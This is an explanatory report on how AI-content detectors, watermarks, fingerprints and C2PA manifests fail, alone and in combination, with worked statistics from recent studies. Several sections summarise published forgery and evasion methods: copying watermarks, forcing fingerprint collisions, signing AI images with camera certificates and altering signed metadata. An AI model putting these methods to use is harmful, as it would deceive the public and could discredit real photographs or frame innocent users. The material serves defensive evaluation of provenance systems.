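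To measure false alarms, Visokay and colleagues used 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, on which almost any flag must be wrong. The two detectors both flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. Requiring both to flag a page would therefore cut false alarms to about 0.3% of pages. Open Pangram alone flagged about 10%, although the team had set its threshold to give 1% false alarms on benchmark text. A likelihood ratio based on the benchmark would have been about ten times too high on the web.

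On RAID, a benchmark of text from many generators, the misses of open Pangram and Binoculars had a correlation of 0.27. Open Pangram missed 28% of the AI-generated texts and Binoculars missed 27.3%. These rates and the correlation imply that about 13% of the texts got past both detectors, compared with 7.6% if the misses were independent. They also imply that Binoculars missed about 47% of the texts that open Pangram missed. Short texts don't explain the overlap, because the correlation was almost the same among texts of similar length.

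Visokay and colleagues left a third detector, Pangram 4, out of their model, arguing that including it as independent "would count the same evidence twice". Pangram 4 is a commercial product from the developer of open Pangram, and the two detectors' misses correlated at 0.43 on RAID and at 0.56 on a set of essays that people had written with AI help.

Excluding Pangram 4 from a model that multiplies evidence was right, but someone using the "any" rule might choose differently. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the RAID texts that open Pangram missed, compared with an implied 47% for Binoculars. Its errors are more closely related to open Pangram's than Binoculars' are, but it makes far fewer. The conditional miss rate is therefore a better guide than the correlation for choosing a second detector.

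### When a new generator arrives

Detectors learn from the output of existing models, so a new model's text can be hard for all of them to detect. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured this with 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published before ChatGPT. They had 23 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite the abstracts. They trained a separate detector on each model's rewrites and set every threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate.

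A detector almost always recognised rewrites by the model it was trained on. Detectors trained on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of rewrites from each of 18 of the 20 later models, but only 26.6% from GPT-5 and 3.8% from Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The vocabulary of these two models differed most from that of their predecessors.

Detectors trained on one model's text worked better on models of the same generation than on models from the same company. A detector trained on a version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, while one trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-5.4. Two detectors trained on different companies' models from the same year may therefore miss much of the same text.

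Nakajima and Mizuno also tested the "any" rule with all 23 detectors. It caught at least 98.6% of every model's rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. That rate would have been 20.6% if the detectors' false alarms were independent, so some of them overlapped, but the 23 detectors still wrongly flagged as many abstracts as about 13 independent ones would.

The alternative was to train one detector on rewrites by all 23 models. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The researchers then raised the thresholds of the 23 separate detectors until together they produced about as few false alarms as the single detector. The set still caught a median of 99.3% of rewrites across the models and missed about one in six of Muse-Glimmer's, so the "any" rule did better than the single detector on the hardest model. Most of the rule's bad reputation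 comes from adding detectors without raising each one's threshold.

Running detectors side by side also gave some protection against a model that none of them had been trained on. Before the set included a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer, the other 22 detectors together missed 17.8% of that model's rewrites. A single detector trained on the same 22 models' output missed more than half.

Pangram's commercial detector wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, so adding it as a second check on that model's text would have helped little.

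How hard a generator's text is to detect depends partly on the detector. In *LLMTrace* (2025), two detectors with different architectures agreed only modestly on which generators were hard (rank correlation 0.40), so combining architectures should help somewhat. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), ensembles were more robust than single detectors but still failed on unfamiliar kinds of text. The features that best separated human from AI text in the training data were also the ones most likely to change outside that data.

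### Fakes that most image detectors miss

Image detectors share blind spots even when they work in different ways. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, often as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 detectors: ten visual classifiers, six multimodal models trained for forensic work, and eight general-purpose multimodal models such as Gemini and GPT.

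For 222 of the fakes (37%), at least three quarters of the 24 detectors failed. For 96 fakes, at least three quarters of the detectors in every family failed. The three families individually reached that level of failure on 314, 217 and 220 fakes. If their failures were independent, all three would reach it together on about 42 fakes, less than half the 96 observed.

Small edits were among the hardest cases. The collection contains 20 edited pictures, each paired with its original photograph, and for 17 of the pairs most detectors accepted both versions. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles to make it look as if a fire hazard had been cleared, and no detector told the two pictures apart.

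Some pairs of detectors complemented each other well. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 240 of the 600 fakes, and a visual classifier called B-Free caught 79 of those, or 33%. B-Free caught 36% of all the fakes, so its misses were nearly independent of Gemini's. Treating an image as fake when either detector flags it would catch 73% of the fakes, up from 60% for Gemini alone, and would wrongly flag at most 4.7% of the photographs.

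That pair was a favorable case. Yu and colleagues tried the "any" rule on all 188 pairs drawn from different families, and only 103 pairs improved in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of photographs accepted. The second detector often added too many false alarms. They kept each detector's usual threshold, so adjusting the thresholds might have improved some of the other pairs.

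### Compressed files and biased tests

Compression is likely to make detectors that look for fine traces in the pixels fail together. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) reports that JPEG compression, resizing and random cropping often erase these traces, and that in earlier tests such detectors did little better than chance on processed pictures. Detectors built on models that link images with language performed better. Two trace-based detectors would therefore be a poor combination for social media pictures, which platforms re-encode on upload.

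This overlap is hard to measure because many test sets store real and generated pictures differently. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) evaluated their own ensemble of three image detectors, which together produce five scores. On 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them generated, the pictures the ensemble got wrong were more heavily compressed than the ones it got right. But all the real faces they checked had one JPEG setting and all the generated ones had another, so a program could have separated the two groups by that setting alone. On a second set of 80 screenshots, neither the ensemble nor any of its detectors did measurably better than chance. Singh and colleagues say they can't tell whether the detectors failed because the pictures were of a new kind or because they no longer had a compression clue to use.

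The widely used GenImage benchmark has a similar bias. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), heavy compression appeared to improve one detector's performance, but re-encoding every image the same way halved the improvement. If two detectors both rely on a clue like this, they will agree closely on the benchmark and fail together on ordinary files.

### What a learned combination can hide

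Singh and colleagues also compared ways of combining the five scores on the faces. Taking the highest score, which amounts to the "any" rule, was 71.9% accurate. A majority vote reached 85.5%, and the ensemble's learned combination reached 94.7%. The "any" rule did badly mainly because one detector wrongly flagged 396 of the 1,000 real faces, and the rule passed on all of these mistakes. A better threshold would have raised that detector's own accuracy from 79.6% to 89.7%, so the thresholds were again part of the problem.

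The learned combination reached 94.7%, the same as the best single detector. Its developers had fitted it to a different collection of pictures. After they refitted it to this one, it reached 98.1% and beat even a similarly tuned version of the best single detector. A learned combination therefore needs labelled examples of the content it will classify, which a fact-checker facing a new generator won't have.

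Three of the ensemble's five scores came from versions of a single detector, AIDE, that differed only in their training. The scores from two of these versions disagreed less often than any other pair. All three versions also depended on the same preparation step, which failed when Singh and colleagues submitted a one-pixel image, so their scores were missing. A fourth score was missing too. The one remaining detector put the chance of AI generation at 2%, yet the ensemble returned 99.85%.

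The ensemble's training data included no missing scores, so its response to them was arbitrary. Singh and colleagues propose adding a fixed rule, outside the learned part, that withholds a verdict unless at least two different architectures have produced a score. A checker using several online services should do something similar, since a failed query is not evidence that a picture is real.

### Non-native writing

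A weak spot that detectors share can cause false alarms as well as misses, and those false alarms can fall on the same people. A study by Liang and colleagues, reviewed in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), ran seven detectors on English essays that Chinese students had written for a language test. The detectors wrongly flagged a large proportion of these essays, and one flagged nearly 98%, but they rarely flagged essays by native speakers. Liang and colleagues attributed this to the detectors' reliance on perplexity, a measure of how surprising the wording is to a language model. People writing in a second language tend to choose common words, which gives their text a low perplexity, like a chatbot's.

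This fault is worse in some detectors than in others. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several on academic writing from 2018 to 2022 by non-native speakers and found false-alarm rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. Detectors that measure how predictable each token is did worst, while others that compare likelihoods more conservatively had rates close to zero.

The "any" rule would work very badly for non-native writers, because one bad detector is enough to flag nearly all of them. The "all" rule would protect them if it included a conservative detector, but not if every detector relied on predictable wording. A calibrated sum would give the worst detector almost no weight, since a flag that nearly every text receives is hardly evidence that a text is AI-generated. But the checker has to calibrate separately on non-native writing, because an average over all writers would hide the detector's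 high false-positive rate on this group.

The "any" rule can also apply implicitly when one person submits several texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, seldom raised false alarms on single essays, but their false-alarm rates rose when one flagged essay was enough to count an applicant as an AI user.

### Accuracy with and without an adversary

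Young and colleagues at Microsoft estimate that the company's own passive detectors could be around 95% accurate on images and videos from known generators, if nobody has altered the content to fool them. They call this figure speculation based on their analyses so far. They also cite research that found off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult benchmarks, so more than three in ten of the images they flagged were flagged wrongly.

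Attacks lower detection sharply. In other cited research, they often pushed the share of deepfakes detected below 70%, and in some cases below 30%, at a threshold set to produce few false alarms. Accuracy, precision and the share detected are different measures, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but an ensemble built around the 95% figure would be designed for the wrong conditions.

Developers can harden a detector by training it on attacked images. In Microsoft's experiments, this cut the success rate from 41% to 2% for attackers who couldn't see inside the detector. Young and colleagues expect such training to stop less sophisticated attackers. But training against the same attacks could make different developers' detectors more alike, as with shared tests in software.

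Young and colleagues recommend offering detectors only to trusted partners, limiting the number of queries, and returning only "real" or "fake" without a confidence score, because scores help an attacker learn how the detector works. Withholding scores is sensible for a single detector, but it makes combining detectors harder because a checker can count flags but can't tell a borderline result from an overwhelming one. A trusted intermediary could collect the scores privately and publish only the combined verdict.

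### When a passive detector adds to a watermark

A passive detector is worth adding to a watermark mainly because much AI-generated content was never watermarked. Young and colleagues see passive detectors as a last resort for content that the other layers miss, and as the main defence against malicious use of open-source models.

Suppose 1,000 AI-generated pictures of the flooded station are circulating and 600 of them carry a watermark. The watermark detector finds 540 of these. A passive detector catches 70% of the remaining 460 pictures, which adds 322 and brings the total to 862. Those 322 include 280 pictures that never had a watermark, so using a stronger watermark couldn't have helped detect them.

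Now suppose a website compresses every picture heavily. The watermark is readable in only 360 pictures, and the passive detector's catch rate falls to 20%, so it catches 128 of the other 640, for a total of 488. Compression has weakened both detectors, though they may still fail independently on any one compressed picture. Paraphrasing can also weaken both kinds of detector for text, although it hurt the watermark more in Bahri and Wieting's test.

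Adding a passive detector also adds false alarms. If the watermark detector wrongly flags 0.01% of real photographs and the passive detector wrongly flags 1%, the "any" rule wrongly flags about 1%, a hundred times the watermark detector's rate. A checker should report which detector flagged the image, since a watermark match and a passive detector's score warrant very different amounts of trust.

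Bahri and Wieting also tried this rule on their watermarked text, tuning the thresholds on a separate set of questions. With Aaronson's watermark and the RoBERTa classifier, the rule was 94.7% accurate, compared with 98.3% for the learned sum. With RADAR, a weaker passive detector, in place of RoBERTa, the "any" rule was 85.4% accurate, worse than the 90.4% for the watermark alone. The learned sum reached 91.5%.

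Binoculars was the most accurate passive detector on its own, at 93.1%, but adding its score to the watermark's raised accuracy to only 96.8%, less than adding RoBERTa's did. Unlike RoBERTa, Binoculars depends on how predictable the wording is, so its errors probably overlap more with the watermark's.

A watermark can make passive detection harder. When Bahri and Wieting strengthened a red-green watermark, the accuracy of watermark detection rose from 58.0% to 90.2%, but the RoBERTa classifier's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 82.2% because the watermark had shifted the wording away from what the classifier had learned to recognise. The combined detector's accuracy still rose, from 96.2% to 98.2%.

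Some detectors that appear to analyze the picture itself rely partly on a visible label. Yu and colleagues tested detectors on 126 fakes, both as posted online and cropped to the picture itself. Cropping lowered the detection rate of general-purpose models by an average of 12.8 percentage points, while that of visual classifiers rose by 5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected one picture of a train because it had the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the same picture without the watermark. Adding such a model to a visible label gives less extra protection than it appears to, since a single crop can remove the evidence for both.

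## Forged marks and layers that contradict each other

Someone who wants to discredit a photograph of a real flood can try to add an AI watermark to it. Under the "any" rule, where a mark in any layer is enough to label an image as AI-generated, they need to fool only one layer, whereas someone passing off a fake as real has to get past them all. A stack is therefore at least as easy to forge as its most forgeable layer. If forgers succeed 2% of the time against one watermark and 97% of the time against another, a provider who adds the second to the first as a defence against removal raises the forgers' success rate from 2% to at least 97%.

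A forger can also make an AI-generated picture look genuine by copying onto it a watermark that some press agencies and camera makers use to show that a photograph is authentic.

### Copied watermarks

*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, distinguishes copying a watermark onto an existing picture from generating a new picture that inherits it. A forger can use the first method to discredit a real photograph and the second to frame a person, because some watermarks identify the user who made the picture. *CSGuard* (2026) describes how a forger could generate a malicious picture that the provider's detector then attributes to an innocent user. The forger doesn't need the provider's model or any knowledge of its watermarking method.

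*WMCopier* (2025) measured how often copied watermarks pass a detector, using both real photographs and AI-generated pictures. It tested four openly available watermarks and the one Amazon uses for its image generator.

| Class of attack | Four open watermarks | Amazon's watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the watermark by averaging many pictures | 11% pass | 28% to 42% pass |
| Learning from marked and unmarked versions of the same pictures | 94% pass | Not tested |
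| Learning from 5,000 marked pictures alone (WMCopier) | 97% pass | 99% to 100% pass |

The detectors for the open watermarks had a 5% false-alarm rate, far higher than a provider would accept, so those figures probably overstate how well the attacks work. The Amazon result is more worrying because it comes from a deployed detector, which usually gave WMCopier's forgeries its highest confidence rating.

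Other forgers need only one marked picture. Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, copied watermarks from single pictures onto 100 new ones. The copies matched 100% of the watermark's bits for CIN, 83% for MBRS and Video Seal, and 61% for TrustMark. The average TrustMark forgery would fall short of the 69 matching bits that a 100-bit detector needs. A copy with 83% of its bits right would easily pass that detector, but it has too many errors for a durable credential's decoder to repair. A checker that only detects whether a watermark is present is therefore easier to fool than one that has to read the identifier.

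Souček and colleagues suggest that TrustMark resists copying because its decoder's output depends heavily on the picture as well as the watermark. They recommend training decoders to reject a watermark copied from a different picture.

Watermarks that survive regeneration can still be easy to forge. Gaussian Shading was one of the two watermarks that held up best in the WARP benchmark, but in *Beyond Detection* (2026) a forged copy matched 99.7% of its bits. Tying the hidden code to the picture's content reduced the match to 49.6%, no better than guessing. *MetaSeal* (2025) also proposes a watermark that depends on the content. Such watermarks are difficult to design because they must still verify after compression and cropping but fail to verify on a different picture, so a provider should test for both.

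It is less clear whether anyone can forge SynthID, Google's image watermark. In *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, Weatherbed reports that a developer claims to have inserted the watermark into other images, but Google denies the claim.

### Fingerprint collisions

A fingerprint collision occurs when two different pictures have fingerprints close enough to match. It can happen by accident, and the risk grows with the size of the registry. If each comparison has a probability p of a false match and the registry holds N pictures, a lookup produces Np false matches on average. With ten million pictures and a p of one in ten million, that is an average of one false match per lookup.

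Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, also tested deliberate collisions. They slightly altered unrelated pictures, trying to make each one the best match for a chosen picture in a registry of nearly 99,000. They limited the alterations with a budget, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel on a scale of 256 levels.

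| Fingerprint | Budget | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| ISC21, a neural network trained to find copies | 4 levels | 87% |
| SSCD, another such network | 4 levels | 60% |
| ISC21 | 8 levels | 100% |
| SSCD | 8 levels | 97% |
| DINOv2-S, a general-purpose network | 8 levels | 36% |
| PDQ, a classical perceptual hash | 16 levels | 6% |
| ISCC, a classical perceptual hash | 16 levels | 4% |

ISC21 and SSCD were also the best at recognising pictures after ordinary edits. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute this to similarity scores that change smoothly as the pixels change, which also lets a forger work out which pixel changes move the score the way they want. PDQ is much harder to forge but couldn't recognise a picture at all after a 15-degree rotation. A provider that chooses a fingerprint only for its low miss rate may therefore choose one that is easy to forge.

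The attackers in this test had access to the networks' internals. Keeping the fingerprinting method secret would make forgery harder, but C2PA's manifest format names the method and includes the fingerprint, so a forger knows what to match.

### Valid manifests with false claims

A forger can obtain a misleading manifest without breaking a signature. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later submitted the image to two C2PA-certified checkers, Adobe's reported the signature as valid, the other reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

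Contradictions can therefore arise within a single layer. Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the timestamp on a signed picture without detection. They then changed the location on a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified checker displayed the false location. The phone leaves GPS data outside the hash so that users can remove it for privacy. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

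Software that isn't designed to deceive can also produce a misleading record. Young and colleagues note that if someone pastes AI-generated pixels into a picture with an editing program that doesn't track the pixels' origin, the program will leave AI out of the manifest. A forger can also draw the Content Credentials icon on a picture, which may fool a person but not a program.

### Checking one layer against another

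A durable credential can reveal that a watermark was copied from another picture, because the picture carrying it won't match the fingerprint in the signed manifest. The hard hash is less useful because it also fails on genuine copies that have been recompressed.

The fingerprint check would also reject some genuine watermarks. Kazempourradi and colleagues put a watermark (TrustMark) and a fingerprint (DINOv2) through the same image edits. They could read the watermark in 62% of the copies and identify 61% by fingerprint. At least one method worked on 69%, compared with 85% if failures were independent. Both therefore worked on 54%, so a checker that required a matching fingerprint would reject about one in eight of the genuine watermarks it could read (8% of all copies). Comparing an image with one stored fingerprint allows a looser threshold than searching a whole registry, so the check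 would reject fewer genuine marks in practice, but a looser threshold also makes forgery easier.

The order of watermarking and fingerprinting also matters, because adding a watermark changed the ISCC fingerprint of 62% of images so much that it no longer matched the original's. A provider that fingerprints its images before watermarking them would create false contradictions in its own files.

A forger can try to pass both checks by copying the watermark and forcing a fingerprint collision. Each attack works separately against some designs, but Kazempourradi and colleagues didn't combine them, and the changes needed for one might spoil the other. It is easier to make a small edit to the marked picture, such as changing the name on the station sign. When an edit covered 1% of a picture, SSCD still matched the original 99% of the time. A robust watermark should also survive, so the provider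 would appear responsible for the new wording.

### The Integrity Clash

Two layers can also disagree when both are working correctly. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) calls one such case the Integrity Clash. A picture has a valid manifest that describes it as human work, while its pixels contain a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Both checks succeed because the signature checker doesn't examine the pixels and the watermark detector doesn't examine the manifest.

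The forger breaks no cryptography. C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made a picture, so the signer can describe an AI-generated image as edited in a photo program and leave its origin out. Nemecek and colleagues sort pictures into four states:

| | No AI watermark detected | AI watermark detected |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid manifest** | Silent Zone | Fragile Provenance |
| **Valid manifest** | Authenticated Content | Dual Signal |

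They divide Dual Signal in two. A picture is Verified Synthetic if its manifest discloses AI generation, and an Authenticated Fake if it doesn't.

The experiment used 500 pictures generated with the image model Stable Diffusion XL. Each picture had four basic versions: one with no marks, one with only a watermark, one with a watermark and an honest manifest, and one with a watermark and a misleading manifest. The watermark was Pixel Seal, which holds 256 bits. For three more versions, the watermarked picture was compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before the misleading manifest was added. That gives 3,500 pictures, and the 2,000 with a misleading manifest are Authenticated Fakes.

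The researchers also submitted one watermarked picture to the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking site. The site found no credential when the picture had no manifest, showed it as AI-generated with the honest manifest, and showed it as human-edited with the misleading one. Its only warning was that the researchers' home-made certificate wasn't on its trust list.

The proposed remedy is a joint audit. A program checks whether the manifest is valid, whether it discloses AI generation, and whether at least 75% of the watermark's bits match. It then looks up the combination of results in the matrix. The audit classified all 3,500 pictures correctly.

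### What the perfect score measures

The score shows that existing tools can detect this contradiction when the watermark is intact. It is little evidence of how they would handle difficult cases, because the test contained none. Unmarked pictures matched about 50% of the bits on average, while every watermarked picture matched at least 90%, even after cropping or a simulated screenshot. With 256 bits, the 75% threshold is eight standard deviations above chance. Once both detectors were correct, the audit only had to combine their results.

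All 3,500 pictures were AI-generated, and none was in the Authenticated Content state, which is for real photographs with valid manifests. The experiment therefore didn't measure how often the audit would wrongly flag an honest photographer's work. The detector was also given the exact 256 bits to expect, but a public checker may not have a picture's identifier in advance.

Kazempourradi and colleagues found that TrustMark's own detector, which accepts any valid message, reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. They advise checking for the expected message instead. Suppose an audit checks 10,000 pictures whose valid manifests don't mention AI, and 100 of them are AI-generated with intact watermarks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the audit flags those 100 and about one real photograph. With a rate of 5.9%, it flags those 100 and about 584 real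 photographs, so only about 15% of the flagged pictures are AI-generated.

An attacker who removes the watermark before signing defeats the audit, because the audit then classifies the picture as Authenticated Content. The missing watermark isn't suspicious, since ordinary photographs have no AI watermark either, although Nemecek and colleagues suggest that removal leaves an observable absence. They concede that when processing destroys a weaker watermark, the result is arguably more dangerous than the Integrity Clash, because even the joint audit can't detect it.

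For example, suppose forgers sign 1,000 AI-generated pictures as human work, and first try to remove the watermark from 200 of them with a method that works 95% of the time. The audit catches 810 pictures and misses 190. If the forgers try removal on all 1,000, the audit catches only 50. It is still worth running, since it takes few resources and today's checkers would catch none of the pictures, but its value depends on forgers not trying to remove the watermark first.

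The audit also gives forgers a new way to attack real photographs. Someone could copy an AI watermark onto a photograph and sign the result as human work, and the audit would label it an Authenticated Fake. They couldn't do this to the photographer's own signed file without breaking its hard hash. If the hash is valid, any watermark was already in the pixels when the signer signed them. A conflict in a validly signed file therefore casts doubt on the signer's account or the detector, but later tampering can't have caused it.

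### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. One such attack needs no forged marks. Someone who wants to discredit a photograph of a real flood uses an AI editor to make a trivial change, such as erasing a bird. The tool adds its watermark and an accurate manifest. A checker that reads only the watermark then reports that the picture is AI-generated or modified, and readers may conclude that the flood never happened.

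The joint audit can't help, because the two layers agree. Young and colleagues propose giving the user more detail by having the checker follow the watermark to the manifest, show a thumbnail of the original photograph and mark the small area that changed. But an attacker can recompress the picture before posting it, which produces a low-confidence result that Young and colleagues would hide from the public. Another company's checker may still display the watermark result alone, so hiding it in one checker doesn't protect the photographer.

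The tools for this attack are now widely available. Google Photos has added SynthID to photographs edited with one of its AI tools since February 2025, though Google notes in *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that some edits are too small to label. Chawake (2026) reports in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images* that Apple now adds the same watermark to some AI-edited photos on iPhones. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Google opened its detector to everyone on 7 October 2026.

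Two weeks later, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool. Someone reading such a verdict can't tell whether it results from a forgotten AI edit, a copied watermark or a detector error.

In the opposite scenario, a forger uses a stolen certificate to sign an AI-generated picture as a camera photograph. An up-to-date list of trusted signers should stop this, but the Nikon case shows how that defence can fail. A checker that gives priority to a valid manifest, as Young and colleagues' procedure does, would also miss some careless forgeries. If the forger left the watermark in place, a checker could find a valid attached manifest alongside a watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a different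 hash. Young and colleagues' table of 60 combinations doesn't include this one.

In their third scenario, someone changes the date on a real photograph so that an old disaster looks current. Young and colleagues recommend ignoring unsigned metadata and displaying only signed details. That is sound advice, but Golaszewski and colleagues got an altered time-stamp and GPS location past certified checkers, so even a file with a valid signature can contain false details.

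An attacker can also cast doubt on a real photograph without altering it, by generating a similar picture with an AI tool and pointing out that the imitation was correctly identified as AI-generated. Young and colleagues suggest that a shared system of manifest stores could help photographers whose work others re-sign as synthetic, because it would hold the original manifest and its signing date.

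### What to show when layers disagree

When layers disagree, a checker can follow one of them, show both results, or show nothing. The table compares these policies for pictures whose valid manifest labels them as human work.

| Picture | Manifest prevails | Watermark prevails | Show both | Show nothing if they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated, watermark intact | Accepted as human work | Flagged as AI | Conflict shown | No result |
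| AI-generated, watermark removed | Accepted as human work | Accepted as human work | Accepted as human work | Accepted as human work |
| Real photograph, copied AI watermark | Accepted as human work | Wrongly flagged as AI | Conflict shown | No result |

No policy for handling conflicts between layers helps with the AI-generated picture whose watermark is gone, because its layers no longer disagree. In the other two cases, each layer is right in one and wrong in the other, so a rule that always favours the same layer tells forgers which one to fool. Showing no result when the layers conflict avoids a wrong verdict, but it lets anyone who can create a conflict block the result.

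Young and colleagues' advice to show the public only high-confidence results makes sense because attackers can easily produce weak signals and most people have no way to judge them. The Intercept (2026) showed how confusing these signals can be when it asked Google's Gemini chatbot about a White House photograph of an arrested activist. Gemini first said that Google's AI had altered the picture, but in a second test it called the picture authentic. The White House didn't dispute the alteration. The presentation may be part of the problem, since Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that the chatbot combines the watermark check with its own reasoning. A plain report of the detector's result would be easier to interpret.

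The policy can also hide good evidence. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell that spread as screenshots in 2026. The watermark survived and exposed the hoax, but a checker that followed Microsoft's advice would have shown the public nothing because the copies were screenshots.

The policy is also uneven, because a forger can hide an AI watermark from the public by recompressing the picture, while a false manifest signed with a trusted certificate still appears as a high-confidence result. Young and colleagues warn that people will trust the errors of the best AI detectors most. The same concern applies to manifests if they are the only evidence people see.

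Young and colleagues accept that checkers must choose between showing less information that is highly reliable and showing more that is less reliable. A reasonable compromise would be to report a conflict to the public without saying which signal is right. The checker could say that it found a certain company's AI watermark and that the signed record doesn't mention AI, and withhold any badge of authenticity. This wording would be accurate for a disguised fake, a real photograph with a small AI edit, or a photograph with a copied watermark, although in the last case the photographer would still have to explain how the watermark got there.

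## Unmarked content and what people infer from a clean scan

Most files that people check have no marks, and a scan that finds none is usually called clean. The picture of the flooded station could scan clean because a photographer took it, because somebody removed the marks, or because the generator never added any. In the last case, signed metadata, watermarks, fingerprints and logs all fail together without any attack by the forger, because each depends on the provider doing something when its system makes the picture.

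### The coverage floor

Let u be the share of AI-generated items that have no provider's mark and appear in no provider's records, and let m be the share of the other AI-generated items that the stack misses. Then

overall miss rate = u + (1 − u)m

Adding more watermarks can't bring their combined miss rate below u, the share of AI-generated items that carry no watermark. Suppose u is 30%, and checking for one watermark misses 5% of the items that carry it. That check then misses 33.5% of all AI-generated items. Unmarked items account for 30 of those 33.5 percentage points, and checks for every other watermark miss them too. The beta factor, which is the share of a layer's misses common to all layers, is therefore about 0.9, even if the layers fail independently on marked content.

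The share of AI-generated content that was never marked has a large effect on what a clean scan means. Suppose a website holds a million pictures, 20% of them AI-generated, and a company advertises a stack that misses 0.1% of AI-generated pictures and never raises a false alarm. If every generator applies the marks, 200 AI-generated pictures scan clean, along with 800,000 human-made ones. The chance that a clean picture is AI-generated is then 0.025%, or about one in 4,000. But if 30% of the AI-generated pictures were never marked, those 60,000 scan clean too, and the chance rises to 7%.

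The table gives this chance for two stacks. Before any scan it is 20%.

| Share of AI pictures never marked | Stack misses 5% of marked pictures | Stack misses 0.1% of marked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 0.025% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| 60% | 13.4% | 13.1% |

The better stack makes a clean scan about fifty times more reassuring if all AI-generated content is marked, but the website's choice of stack barely matters if 30% of that content is unmarked.

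The averages also don't show who made the unmarked pictures. Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 AI-generated pictures are meant to deceive, and their makers use only tools that add no marks, while everyone else's tools mark everything. The better stack then flags nearly all the honest AI-generated pictures and none of the deceptive ones, so deceptive fakes go from 1% of all the pictures to 1.2% of the clean ones. A picture with a clean scan is therefore slightly more likely to be a deceptive fake than one picked at random from the full set.

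All of this assumes that the checker runs every provider's detector. According to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, many large technology companies have introduced detectors in recent months. Other companies' output will look unmarked to someone who runs only one of these detectors, unless it carries the same watermark.

### Which generators apply marks

Nobody has measured u directly for the content that circulates online, but audits of generators give a partial idea. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38% of them. Nemecek and colleagues cite an 18% adoption rate for C2PA-style labelling among generators. These are shares of systems, though, and a few systems produce many of the pictures. If the largest providers mark their output and the small ones don't,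 the unmarked share of pictures could be well below 62%.

Popular tools looked better at marking their output a year later. In September 2026, seven weeks after the EU's marking duty took effect for new systems, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026, *Drowning in AI Slop*) used ten of them to generate 17 pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen had machine-readable marks. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

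For six of the ten tools, however, metadata was the only machine-readable mark that the researchers could find. Some of these tools may also add a watermark, but the public can't read it. Three others, from Google, OpenAI and Runway, used Google's SynthID watermark, so one detector can cover all three companies, but one weakness in SynthID could also expose all three. Rijsbosch and colleagues then posted the files on social media, downloaded them again, and found that most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. Files in circulation are therefore more likely to be unmarked than files fresh from a generator.

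For text, the evidence comes mainly from the providers. Anthropic warns that a missing mark doesn't rule out AI, partly because the text may have come from a Claude model that did not yet support marking. A clean scan of an essay from 2025 is therefore no evidence of whether Claude wrote it.

There is even less evidence for audio. *Indicator's AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes tests of several providers, including the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. Seven of the providers appeared to have no public detection tool. Only one company had a tool that recognised every image from its own generator. The tests don't show whether the audio generators mark their output, but a mark doesn't help listeners if the public can't check it.

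Even if every developer complied with marking rules, some AI content would still be unmarked, because people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can remove a watermarking step from its software. Nemecek and colleagues generated their test pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, which comes with such a step, and they switched it off so that it wouldn't interfere with their own watermark. The European Commission reports that about half of the signatories to its Code are small and recent companies, which suggests that marking is spreading beyond the largest companies, but signing the Code doesn't prevent users from switching it off in software they can edit.

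### Which platforms show the marks

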